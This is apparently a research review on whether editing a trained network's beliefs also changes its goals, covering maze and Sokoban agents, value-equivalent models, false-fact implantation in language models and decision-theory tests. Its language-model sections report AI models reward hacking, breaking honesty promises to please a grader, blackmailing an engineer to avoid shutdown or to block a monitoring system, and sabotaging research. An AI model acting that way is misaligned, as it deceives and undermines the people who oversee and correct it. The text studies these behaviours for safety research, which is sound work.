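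Mini and colleagues' edit for the top-right corner is harder to classify as a change to beliefs or goals. They compared the network's activity in a maze before and after opening a path to the extreme top-right square. Adding the difference to the network's activity drew the agent to the corner. They suspect that this raised the priority of going there, but it could also have made the network represent an open path.

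To tell whether an edit changed an agent's belief or its goal, an experimenter would need an agent that uses the cheese's location in more than one way. Suppose a network learned to approach cheese in mazes with white walls and avoid it in mazes with black walls. If an edit changed where the network represents the cheese, the agent should approach the edited location in a white maze and avoid it in a black one. If the edit only marked a place to go, the agent would go there in both. Mini's network had earned reward only by approaching cheese, so it may not represent "the cheese is there" separately from "go there".

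The experiment therefore supports the premise that edits act on representations that reward training produced, but it doesn't clearly show that editing a belief changed a goal.

Later work on maze agents points to a different risk. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and color. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the rest trained on one and then another. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in the mazes, including some with shapes and colors that no agent had seen in training. They gave each object a score for each agent, and for about 90 percent of new pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than color. Agents trained on a second object also kept some attraction to features of the first.

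Brown and Young studied behavior and did not edit the networks. But if an agent is attracted to particular features, changing which features it represents could revive an old goal. For example, an agent could be trained first on red crosses and then on black rings. If an edit then made it represent a ring as a cross, it might pursue the ring because it was still attracted to crosses, which its latest training never rewarded.

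### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The game is useful because the layout of the walls, the route the agent plans and the targets it has to fill are easy to tell apart on the board, and the agent's network might also represent them separately.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network trained from reward to play Sokoban, with no explicit model of the game. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues fitted linear decoders, known as probes, to the activity at each square of the board. One probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether it would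 push a box off the square, and which way.

Both probes did much better than probes that received only the board. Adding activity from neighboring squares hardly improved them, so the network stores the plan for a square in the units for that square. Across the whole board, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends, changed when problems arose, and became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

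Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern that the probe associated with never going there to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction they wanted to the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the final layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded 98.8 percent of the time and edits to a box's path 80.6 percent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent, respectively, for random patterns of similar size. In the two earlier layers, edits to the agent's path succeeded at least 90 percent of the time, but edits to the box's path only 56 and 73 percent.

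In every successful case, the agent still pushed the boxes onto the targets, so the edit changed how it reached its goal but not the goal itself. This weakens the inference from brains to networks. But Bush and colleagues edited the agent's representation of its own future moves, rather than its representation of the board. An agent can represent a square as one it will never enter without representing a wall there.

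Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design in more detail. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold the planned paths of the agent and the boxes. Eight others mostly mark where the targets, boxes and agent are. Erasing what the path channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

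They also compared how often direct edits to these channels and edits based on probes made the agent take a different action. For the channels that represent box movements, direct edits worked 86.3 percent of the time and probe-based edits 82.5 percent. For agent movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing with a probe may therefore change units that have nothing to do with the belief being edited.

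The network builds a plan by starting short path segments at the boxes, the agent and the targets, then extending them square by square. At a wall, activity in the path channels becomes negative. This negative activity spreads back along the path and erases it, so another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity near a wall to be positive in one level, the network planned a route through the wall.

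This is the closest either Sokoban team came to editing a belief about the world. The network planned as if the wall were open, which made its plan a bad one, but the goal was still to connect a box to a target.

However, the edited units have mixed coding, representing both walls and something like value. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the path channels work somewhat like a value function, because positive activity spreads from targets, negative activity spreads from obstacles, and the network chooses the route with the strongest activity. To represent that a wall is gone, an editor can raise the activity there, but raising it too far may make the network choose the new route even when a better one exists. Editing an earlier signal that detects the wall would be safer, since the rest of the network could then compute the route's value.

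The agent's preference for short routes is even harder to preserve. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but activity in the path channels does not weaken as a path gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter path because its segments meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. So an edit that delayed one segment could change which routes the agent prefers, even though no unit represents a preference for short ones.

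Some edits to the planning process are harmless or even useful. The network learned on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the connections that extend paths 40 percent stronger. The network kept its goal of filling the targets after this change to its weights.

An edit can also fail because the network does not use the information the probe found. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), probes could decode the board from a network that generates board-game moves, but the decoded board had only a weak causal link to those moves. When the network made an illegal move, the decoded board was often more accurate than the move. It is therefore doubtful that editing a fact represented in this network would act on what guides its behavior. That assumption held up better in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*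 (2026), which studied networks that predict the next frames of the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the state of the game almost as well as more complex probes, and changes to the represented state had closely matching effects on the networks' output (correlations above 0.95).

### When a model keeps only what its goal needs

A network that has learned only to estimate value may not represent the information an editor wants to change. Suppose the left door of a hall leads to room A and the right door leads to room B, and each room is three steps from the only reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, both rooms are worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. A model that swaps the doors gives the same values as the correct model, so training on value alone cannot correct the mistake. An editor looking for the network's belief about where the left door leads might find nothing.

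In 2020, Grimm and colleagues formally defined this idea. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same updated values for a chosen set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and value functions. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, adding policies and value functions to the set rules out more models, until only the true one is left. In the example, a second goal one step from A and five from B would make A worth 0.9 and B worth 0.59, so the model with the doors swapped would give the wrong values.

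MuZero, which learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, plans with a model of this kind. Training adjusts the model to predict rewards, values and the moves that planning recommends, but doesn't require it to reproduce the board or screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a modest smoothness assumption, that this training also pushes the model toward the correct values for the policy that generated the training data.

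The model can therefore be wrong about what would happen under other policies. Jinke He and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly. MuZero can still plan with this model because its planning favors moves to which its policy already gives high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

These findings support the premise that reward shapes what networks represent, perhaps more strongly than it shapes the hippocampal map. A rat's place fields may crowd around food, but the rat still has fields in the rest of the room, whereas a value-equivalent model can leave out any distinction that does not affect reward. This also makes the effects of an edit harder to interpret. If an edit made an unfamiliar route look best, MuZero would have to plan where its model is least reliable. The resulting odd behavior could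 be mistaken for a new goal when a bad prediction had caused it.

### Training that favors a neutral model

One way to reduce reward's influence is to train a network to predict what it will observe. If the two rooms look different, the network then has to learn which door leads to which room, whatever each room is worth. The Breakout and Pong models learned this way.

Many agents learn from both reward and prediction. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) studied agents with three parts: an encoder that processes observations, a network that estimates value, and a model that predicts what comes next. They compare these parts to the visual cortex, the striatum and the hippocampus, respectively. Adding the prediction task improved learning and made it more stable, especially in small networks. The changes in each part resembled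 changes that neuroscientists have recorded in the brain.

This division resembles the one O'Keefe and Nadel proposed, but it is incomplete. Both tasks can shape the encoder, so its units may mix facts about the world with information about value. Old goals can also leave a trace in the predictive model through the agent's habits, as they do in the successor representation. Training the model on random exploration could reduce this trace.

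Training on many goals can have a similar effect. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent competent at enough goals must contain a model of its environment. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules do not change, and every state is reachable from every other.
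- The agent observes the full state of the environment, and its choice of action is not random.
- The agent can pursue any goal that consists of up to *n* subgoals in order, or of a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If *n* is greater than 1, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

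|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if *P* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth. The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals.

The proof has the agent choose between two goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70 percent of the time. One goal is for the door to open at most *k* times in ten pulls, and the other is for it to open more than *k* times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or less, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7 or more. We can infer from where it switches that the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

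Agents that aim only for immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one need not reveal anything about these probabilities. But the method is more robust than the theorem's conditions suggest. In a random environment with 20 states, it recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent cannot fully observe, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half.

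An agent that meets these conditions needs a model that serves more than one goal, which weakens the premise that reward distorts a network's beliefs. But the theorem does not locate the model in the network or prove that the agent plans with it. The same units could still carry information about both the world and the goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) comes a little closer to what an editor needs to know by examining what an agent's memory must contain when nobody tells the agent its task.

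The theorem also covers new goals in the same world, whereas a belief edit keeps the goal and changes the world the agent represents. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because the agent needs to know which variables cause which. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still respond badly to a correct edit.

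In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recovered models of the world by searching for the one that best fitted an agent's estimates of each action's value under several goals. They prove that in a finite world without chance, one goal is enough to recover the model for almost any choice of rewards. This result does not cover the two-door example because its rooms have exactly equal values, but a small random bonus in each room would almost always break the tie. In a finite world with chance, their general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states.

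In practice, far fewer goals were enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated arm to four positions. The agents' value estimates were rough, but the recovered model of the arm was very accurate. New policies trained entirely inside that model could make the arm reach a chosen speed almost optimally, although the original agents had been rewarded only for reaching positions.

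They then trained one agent to drive a simulated car to certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true physics. This is the most direct evidence against the premise that reward shapes a network's beliefs, since agents with different goals ended up with nearly the same model. However, the recovery method may account for part of the match, because the two models should not have shared their errors so closely if most of those errors had come from the agents' different training.

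The result also suggests that editing a belief in such an agent would be laborious. The agent's model of its environment is implicit in its values for many goals, so changing where it believes a door is would require changing all the affected values consistently. The edit is less likely to disturb the agent's current goal, because that goal is an input that can be left unchanged.

### Where brains and trained networks differ

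A game-playing network learns through backpropagation rather than dopamine. This algorithm calculates how each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection accordingly. It supplies the information about later connections that Kumar's model needed and that place cells have no known way to get, so reward may shape a network's representations more thoroughly than an animal's. But developers can stop errors in value from reaching the part of the network that models the world, and train that part only on prediction.

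Researchers usually freeze a network's weights before they edit its activity, so the edit changes no connections. The laser in Robinson's experiment, by contrast, left a lasting change in the map. In a frozen network, an edit fades unless the editor repeats it or the network's memory carries it forward. Bush and colleagues had to repeat part of their edit at every step. *RolloutFaith* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether an edit's effect persists in three kinds of world model. It compares predictions with and without the edit, using the same actions and random noise, both immediately and as the model continues to run.

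Freezing also keeps further learning from turning a belief edit into a goal change. Suppose an edit makes a maze agent represent cheese in an empty corner. A frozen agent goes there and finds nothing. An agent that is still learning gets a negative TD error there, which could lower the value it attaches to cheese everywhere and so weaken its goal of getting cheese.

The greatest advantage of working with a network is that an editor can read and set every unit, run exactly the same situation with and without an edit, and trace which units the later layers use. Neuroscientists usually have to rely on a decoder fitted to a sample of cells. Even with this access, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in their small network. Labeling every channel still would not have revealed the network's preference for short routes, which depends on how fast activity spreads between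 channels.

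## Changing what language models believe

A maze agent learns where the cheese is because finding cheese earns it reward. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, learns most of what it represents about the world by predicting text. Pretraining adjusts its weights to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents, and scores it only on those predictions. Developers train most of its helpfulness, refusals and manner later, using example conversations and reinforcement learning.

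Learning facts before goals resembles learning a successor representation through random exploration, which favored neither A nor C. If a model learned where Lisbon is before it had any goals, editing that fact should not require changing them. The inference from reward-shaped brains to artificial networks therefore looks weaker for language models than for agents trained on reward alone.

The separation is incomplete, though. Reinforcement learning can adjust the same weights that hold the facts, and the pretraining text is full of characters with goals. In its account of a "persona selection model", Anthropic argues that human-like behavior seems to be the default for AI assistants, rather than something developers have to work to instill. If so, pretraining supplies characters along with facts, and some of those facts are about how an AI is likely to behave. Editing a belief about AIs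 could therefore affect a model's behavior more directly than editing a belief about Lisbon.

### Three ways to change a belief

One method overwrites a single fact in the weights. Suppose a layer of the network multiplies an incoming pattern *k* by a matrix of weights *W*, and the pattern for the best cake-baking temperature leads the model to write "350°F". The editor looks for a change Δ to the weights such that

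(W + Δ)k = v*

where *v** is an output pattern that leads to "450°F". To leave other facts alone, the editor also requires Δk₀ = 0 for each pattern *k₀* that belongs to one of them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a method called AlphaEdit that works roughly like this. It uses the same geometry as the edit that moved position and spared reward, and it has the same limit. It protects only the patterns that the editor has sampled, so an editor who sampled nothing but facts has done nothing to protect a goal.

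An editor can also add a pattern to the network's activity as it runs, without changing the weights, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic found a representation of the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs in training. Shifting the model's activity against that representation changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. The model may have been using the information about the grader, but pushing a network away from its normal activity can also simply make it perform worse.

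Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, trains the model further on invented documents that treat the new fact as true. In their version, Slocum and colleagues first describe a world in which cakes bake at 450°F, including the background and consequences of that fact. Another language model then writes articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers mix 40,000 of these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict all the text.

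The web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document keep the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations. Højmark and colleagues left both out because their models could recall an implanted fact when asked but often failed to use it in coding tasks. An edit strong enough to affect what a model does may therefore also lead it to mention the fact where it is irrelevant.

Documents seem to teach models facts better than conversations do. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) converted documents about Claude into questions and answers with the same content, and the models trained on the documents recalled the facts better. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents. A model trained on conversations containing unfamiliar claims might instead learn that the assistant tends to make things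 up.

### How deep the changes go

Researchers usually count a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves as though the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues wanted to distinguish this from mere repetition, so they implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a large open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and measured three things:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. A model that believes in 450°F cakes should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for the extra wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
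- Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge, such as a warning that the model has just been trained on something false, or a debate with another model that points out contradictions.
- Internal representation is whether the network's activity for the false fact resembles its activity for true ones.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without its consequences. A persuasive prompt did well on generality, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Synthetic documents did well on all three measures for most facts. Asking a model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text), made little difference, but this may be because current models aren't trained to question what they firmly believe.

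The weakest results came from claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A model that acts on an edited belief in one setting and on the old belief in another may therefore seem to have two goals when its belief was only partly edited.

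Slocum and colleagues also trained probes specifically to detect false facts, using a smaller model implanted with 20 false facts and 20 true ones. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before then. Even when a probe detects a false fact, that does not prove the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and a probe could pick up traces of those words.

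### Side effects on other beliefs

Some changes to related beliefs are desirable. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model that comes to believe a new planet has been discovered might also expect new astronomy textbooks. But training can affect much more than the fact and its consequences. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activity strongly enough for a researcher to work out the subject.

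In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. To measure this ability, they averaged how likely a model was to call each of 24 real things real rather than fictional, then subtracted the same average for 24 fictional things, such as Hogwarts. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so an editor who checked only those tests would have missed the damage.

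Sutradhar and Roger's alternative is to train one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded in the prompt by the fact it is about. A user can then put a new false fact in the prompt, and the model often treats it as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new facts, it did so 86 percent of the time after training on 10,000 facts, versus 9 percent for the original model. It also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, perhaps because it had learned to treat the false facts as dependent on the prompt. But it was easier to argue out of these beliefs than a model trained on documents about one fact.

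An edit can also spill over through a model's own inferences. In preliminary tests, Højmark and colleagues took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional European Union law requiring a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Its goal had not changed, but the edit had altered its belief about what would serve that goal, a belief the documents never mentioned.

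### The same goal with a new belief

Suppose documents convince a travel-booking model that an airline has collapsed, and it stops booking the airline's flights. Its goal is still to serve customers, but it now pursues that goal differently. If it also starts hiding hotel fees from customers, its belief about the airline can't explain this, and its goal may have changed. Another possibility is the kind of damage Sutradhar and Roger found, since a model that has become less sure what is real might treat its customers as characters in a story.

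Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence of a goal staying the same. They studied two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. The documents described what the grader and the leaders favored but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

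In the test, a model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. With the late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The change of belief multiplied the odds of promise-breaking by nearly 70 in the late version but only by about two in the early one.

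Both copies seem to have been trying to satisfy the grader, but with different beliefs about what would satisfy it. This explains the difference between 9 and 87 percent more simply than one copy having lost its values, and the late version's written reasoning often made it explicit. Both copies already had the bad goal, and their beliefs about the grader determined whether it led them to lie.

Both copies in the early version broke promises far less often than the model had before reading the documents. The copies held opposite beliefs about the grader, so those beliefs can't explain why both changed in the same direction. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent for the model. An edit's subject matter may therefore influence conduct separately from the belief it implants, and an editor could easily mistake that effect for a shift in goals.

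The contrast between the two versions also qualifies the argument from the order of training. Reinforcement learning seems to have made o3's behavior depend much more on one belief, even if pretraining teaches facts without regard to any goal. Training another model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Beliefs about what earns reward are probably tied more closely to a language model's goals than other beliefs are.

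### A belief that did not guide later learning

A belief edit can also change what a model learns afterward. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without disclosing that it was insecure, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training used examples of bad conduct and did not teach a fact, so the result is only indirect evidence about belief edits. But it suggests that a model can generalize from one narrow behavior to a whole character.

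Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this by changing a belief first. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. If a model is told during training that hacking is acceptable, it can learn to hack without becoming misaligned more broadly. To implant the same idea in advance, Jose and Stastny trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that described hacking as a way to help developers find and fix vulnerabilities.

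The belief passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. The model approved of hacking in related tasks, defended this view in debate, and judged its own hacks more favorably. Jose and Stastny then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and it learned to hack. On a combined scale of misalignment, where higher is worse, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models given the idea in their prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

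Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misalignment, even though the documents denied that the two are linked. The documents also made the model start hacking sooner, so it was rewarded for hacking during more of its training, which might explain part of the difference.

In another run of the experiment, the documents instead linked hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that then learned to hack also adopted those stances. This is close to a delayed coupled effect, because the documents changed how later training affected the models' values. It supports the earlier caution about editing a network that is still learning. It also suggests that documents can create a new association more predictably than they can break an old one.

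Jose and Stastny also tested the model after the documents but before the reinforcement learning, which makes this one of the closest approaches to measuring values before and after a belief edit. Misalignment had risen only in a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. However, the claim that hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgment, so we can't infer from this result what editing an ordinary fact would do. Slocum and colleagues edited ordinary facts, but they measured belief rather than values. Combining the two approaches would mean implanting something like the cake temperature and then running the full set of misalignment tests.

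Political opinions raise the same difficulty because they mix beliefs with values. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations affected its answers to related questions less when the questions were further in meaning from those conversations. But the training also affected the model's results on a separate task that measured gender bias.

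### Documents about the model itself

Some of the facts a model learns are about itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without showing examples of it. Depending on the documents, the models hacked more or less than before. A model that takes itself to be Claude can treat a factual claim about what Claude does as a description of how to act.

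Kutasov and colleagues used this connection deliberately. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

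Kutasov and colleagues think that the original model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. On this account, the stories changed the model's expectation about how AIs behave, and its own behavior changed as a result. It would be hard to say whether a belief or a goal had changed, because the model's expectation about AIs partly determined what it did, as a goal would.

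Experimental models that recalled the constitution's contents better also tended to blackmail less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved both their recall and their behavior.

Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found examples of this too. They trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests, and the model's rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Transcripts with better ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 percent. But training on situations close to the tests did not reduce misalignment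 on separate audits. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma led to better results on those audits, with far less text.

A belief edit that generalizes poorly is less likely to alter a model's goals everywhere, but any harmful effects may appear only in situations that nobody tests.

A model can also learn about Claude without fully identifying with it. After the constitution training, models answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The effect of a belief about Claude's character therefore depends on whether the model also believes that the character in the scenario is Claude.

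## Tests that separate a changed belief from a changed goal

Suppose an agent in a maze can eat a crumb worth 0.6 where it stands, or try a door that leads to cheese worth 1. The agent can't see the door yet, but its network represents the door as open with a probability of 0.8, and a trip to a shut door earns nothing. An option's appeal is its probability of success times its worth, so the cheese has an appeal of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. That is more than the crumb's 0.6, so the agent heads for the door. An editor then shifts the network's representation of the door from open toward shut, and the agent eats the crumb instead.

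The edit may have worked as intended and lowered the probability to 0.4, which gives the cheese an appeal of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Or it may have left the probability alone and halved what the cheese is worth to the agent, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The editor could offer crumbs of different sizes to establish that the cheese's appeal is now 0.4, but this test would not show whether the probability or the worth had changed.

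### What choices alone leave open

Decision theorists have studied this problem since the 1950s. In their standard formula, the agent gives each possible state of the world *s*, such as "the door is open", a probability p(s). An option *f* leads to the outcome f(s) in that state, and *u* measures what the outcome is worth. The agent prefers the option with the highest total:

p(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

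The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, only one set of probabilities fits them. But the result assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives a short proof that the probabilities are not unique without this assumption. We can replace the agent's probabilities p(s) with any others q(s), none of them zero, and multiply the worth of every outcome in state *s* by p(s)/q(s). Each term in the expected-utility sum stays the same, because q(s) × p(s)/q(s) = p(s), so the agent ranks all its options exactly as before.

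For example, suppose one agent thinks the door has a 0.4 chance of being open. Another puts the chance at 0.8, but values everything half as much when the door is open and three times as much when it is shut. The two agents will always make the same choices between cheese, crumbs and bets on the door.

The value of money can depend on the state in ordinary life too. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, imagines a woman who thinks her paralyzed husband has a 10 percent chance of recovering. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thought recovery 90 percent likely. But she values money more if her husband recovers and can enjoy it with her (81 times as much, given these numbers).

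The ambiguity can matter when the agent can influence the state, because the versions can then predict different choices. Some theorists call it harmless on the grounds that all the versions predict the same choices. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the example of an insurer that attributes the wrong beliefs to a client whose conduct affects the risk. When new information arrives, the insurer may offer a policy that the client accepts but that encourages the wrong conduct. Someone editing an agent's beliefs faces a similar problem, because many agents can change the state themselves, for example by opening or shutting a door.

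Ordinary choices alone are not enough to separate a changed belief from a changed goal. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) also used the preferences a person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and required the person's actual preferences to be consistent with them. However, *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, so it may not be unique. In Karni's later theory, people can take actions that affect what happens and receive information before they choose. The theory assumes that information changes their beliefs but not their tastes.

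### When the agent may plan badly

These theories assume that the agent chooses well by its own standards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner includes the agent's biases and false beliefs. The paper shows that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. An agent that runs to cheese might want cheese and plan well, or it might hate cheese and reliably choose whatever it hates most.

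Scientists usually choose the simplest of such rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so the cheese-hater is about as simple as the cheese-lover. Some of the simplest explanations are empty, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and its planner just lists its behavior. Watching the agent in more mazes does not necessarily help. An observer has to assume something about what counts as sensible planning or a plausible goal.

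The tests below assume that the agent plans competently both before and after the edit. An editor can check part of this by running the unedited agent in a maze where the door really is shut and the agent knows it. If that agent searches for another way to the cheese, the edited one should too. If the unedited agent stands at the door, the same behavior after the edit doesn't indicate a lost goal.

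*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test a model that predicts an agent's goals through separate belief and desire channels. The researchers edited one channel, put a simulated agent into the same altered mental state, and compared the goal the agent then pursued with the model's prediction. They note that accurate predictions without edits would not have shown that the two channels were separate.

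The table shows what to expect if the edit changed only the belief about the door, if it changed only the agent's interest in cheese, and if it made the agent avoid the door for its own sake.

| Test | Believes the door is shut | Wants cheese less | Dislikes the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent for other things behind the door | Avoids the door for all of them | Uses the door as before | Avoids the door for all of them |
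| Put the cheese on the near side | Takes it | Prefers the crumb | Takes it |
| Show the agent that the door is open | Goes through | Prefers the crumb | Still avoids it |
| Compare with an edit aimed at the cheese's worth | Different results | Similar results | Different results |
| Check read-outs fitted before the edit | Door read-out moves | Goal read-out moves | Neither need move |

### Several goals behind one door

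Richens and colleagues treat an agent's environment, goal and behavior as linked, so that any two can determine the third. Inferring a goal from behavior generally requires watching the agent in several environments, and inferring its model of the environment requires giving it several goals. If we assume the agent plans well by its own model, rather than by the true one, their method recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes.

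An editor can use the same principle with the door. Suppose the agent fetches whatever it is told to, and the cheese, a lamp and a bell are all behind the door. An edit that makes the agent believe the door is shut should affect all three errands, while one that makes it less interested in cheese should affect only the cheese errand.

Opening a long corridor to the same room also helps. If walking it subtracts 0.3 from the reward, an agent that still values the cheese at 1 would gain 0.7, which is better than the crumb. An agent that values the cheese at 0.5 would gain only 0.2 and stay with the crumb.

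An agent that dislikes the door would also take the corridor, so the editor needs another task, one in which a shut door is useful. The editor could tell the agent to keep a ball from rolling out of the hall. An agent that believes the door is shut can leave the ball alone, but one that knows the door is open and dislikes going near it has to block the ball some other way.

This test is impossible with an agent that has only pursued one goal, like the cheese-seeking maze network. It can also mislead when an agent stores separate values for each errand instead of a single record of the door. An edit might then change the route to the cheese but not the routes to the lamp and the bell. The agent would appear to have lost interest in cheese, even though the edit had changed only part of a belief.

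### Moving the cheese or lowering its worth

The psychologists' test described earlier makes an outcome less attractive to an animal. In its standard counterpart, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, the experimenter delivers the food whether or not the animal acts, so the action no longer affects whether food arrives. This changes what the animal has reason to believe about its action, rather than what the outcome is worth. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reports using both tests with the same rats.

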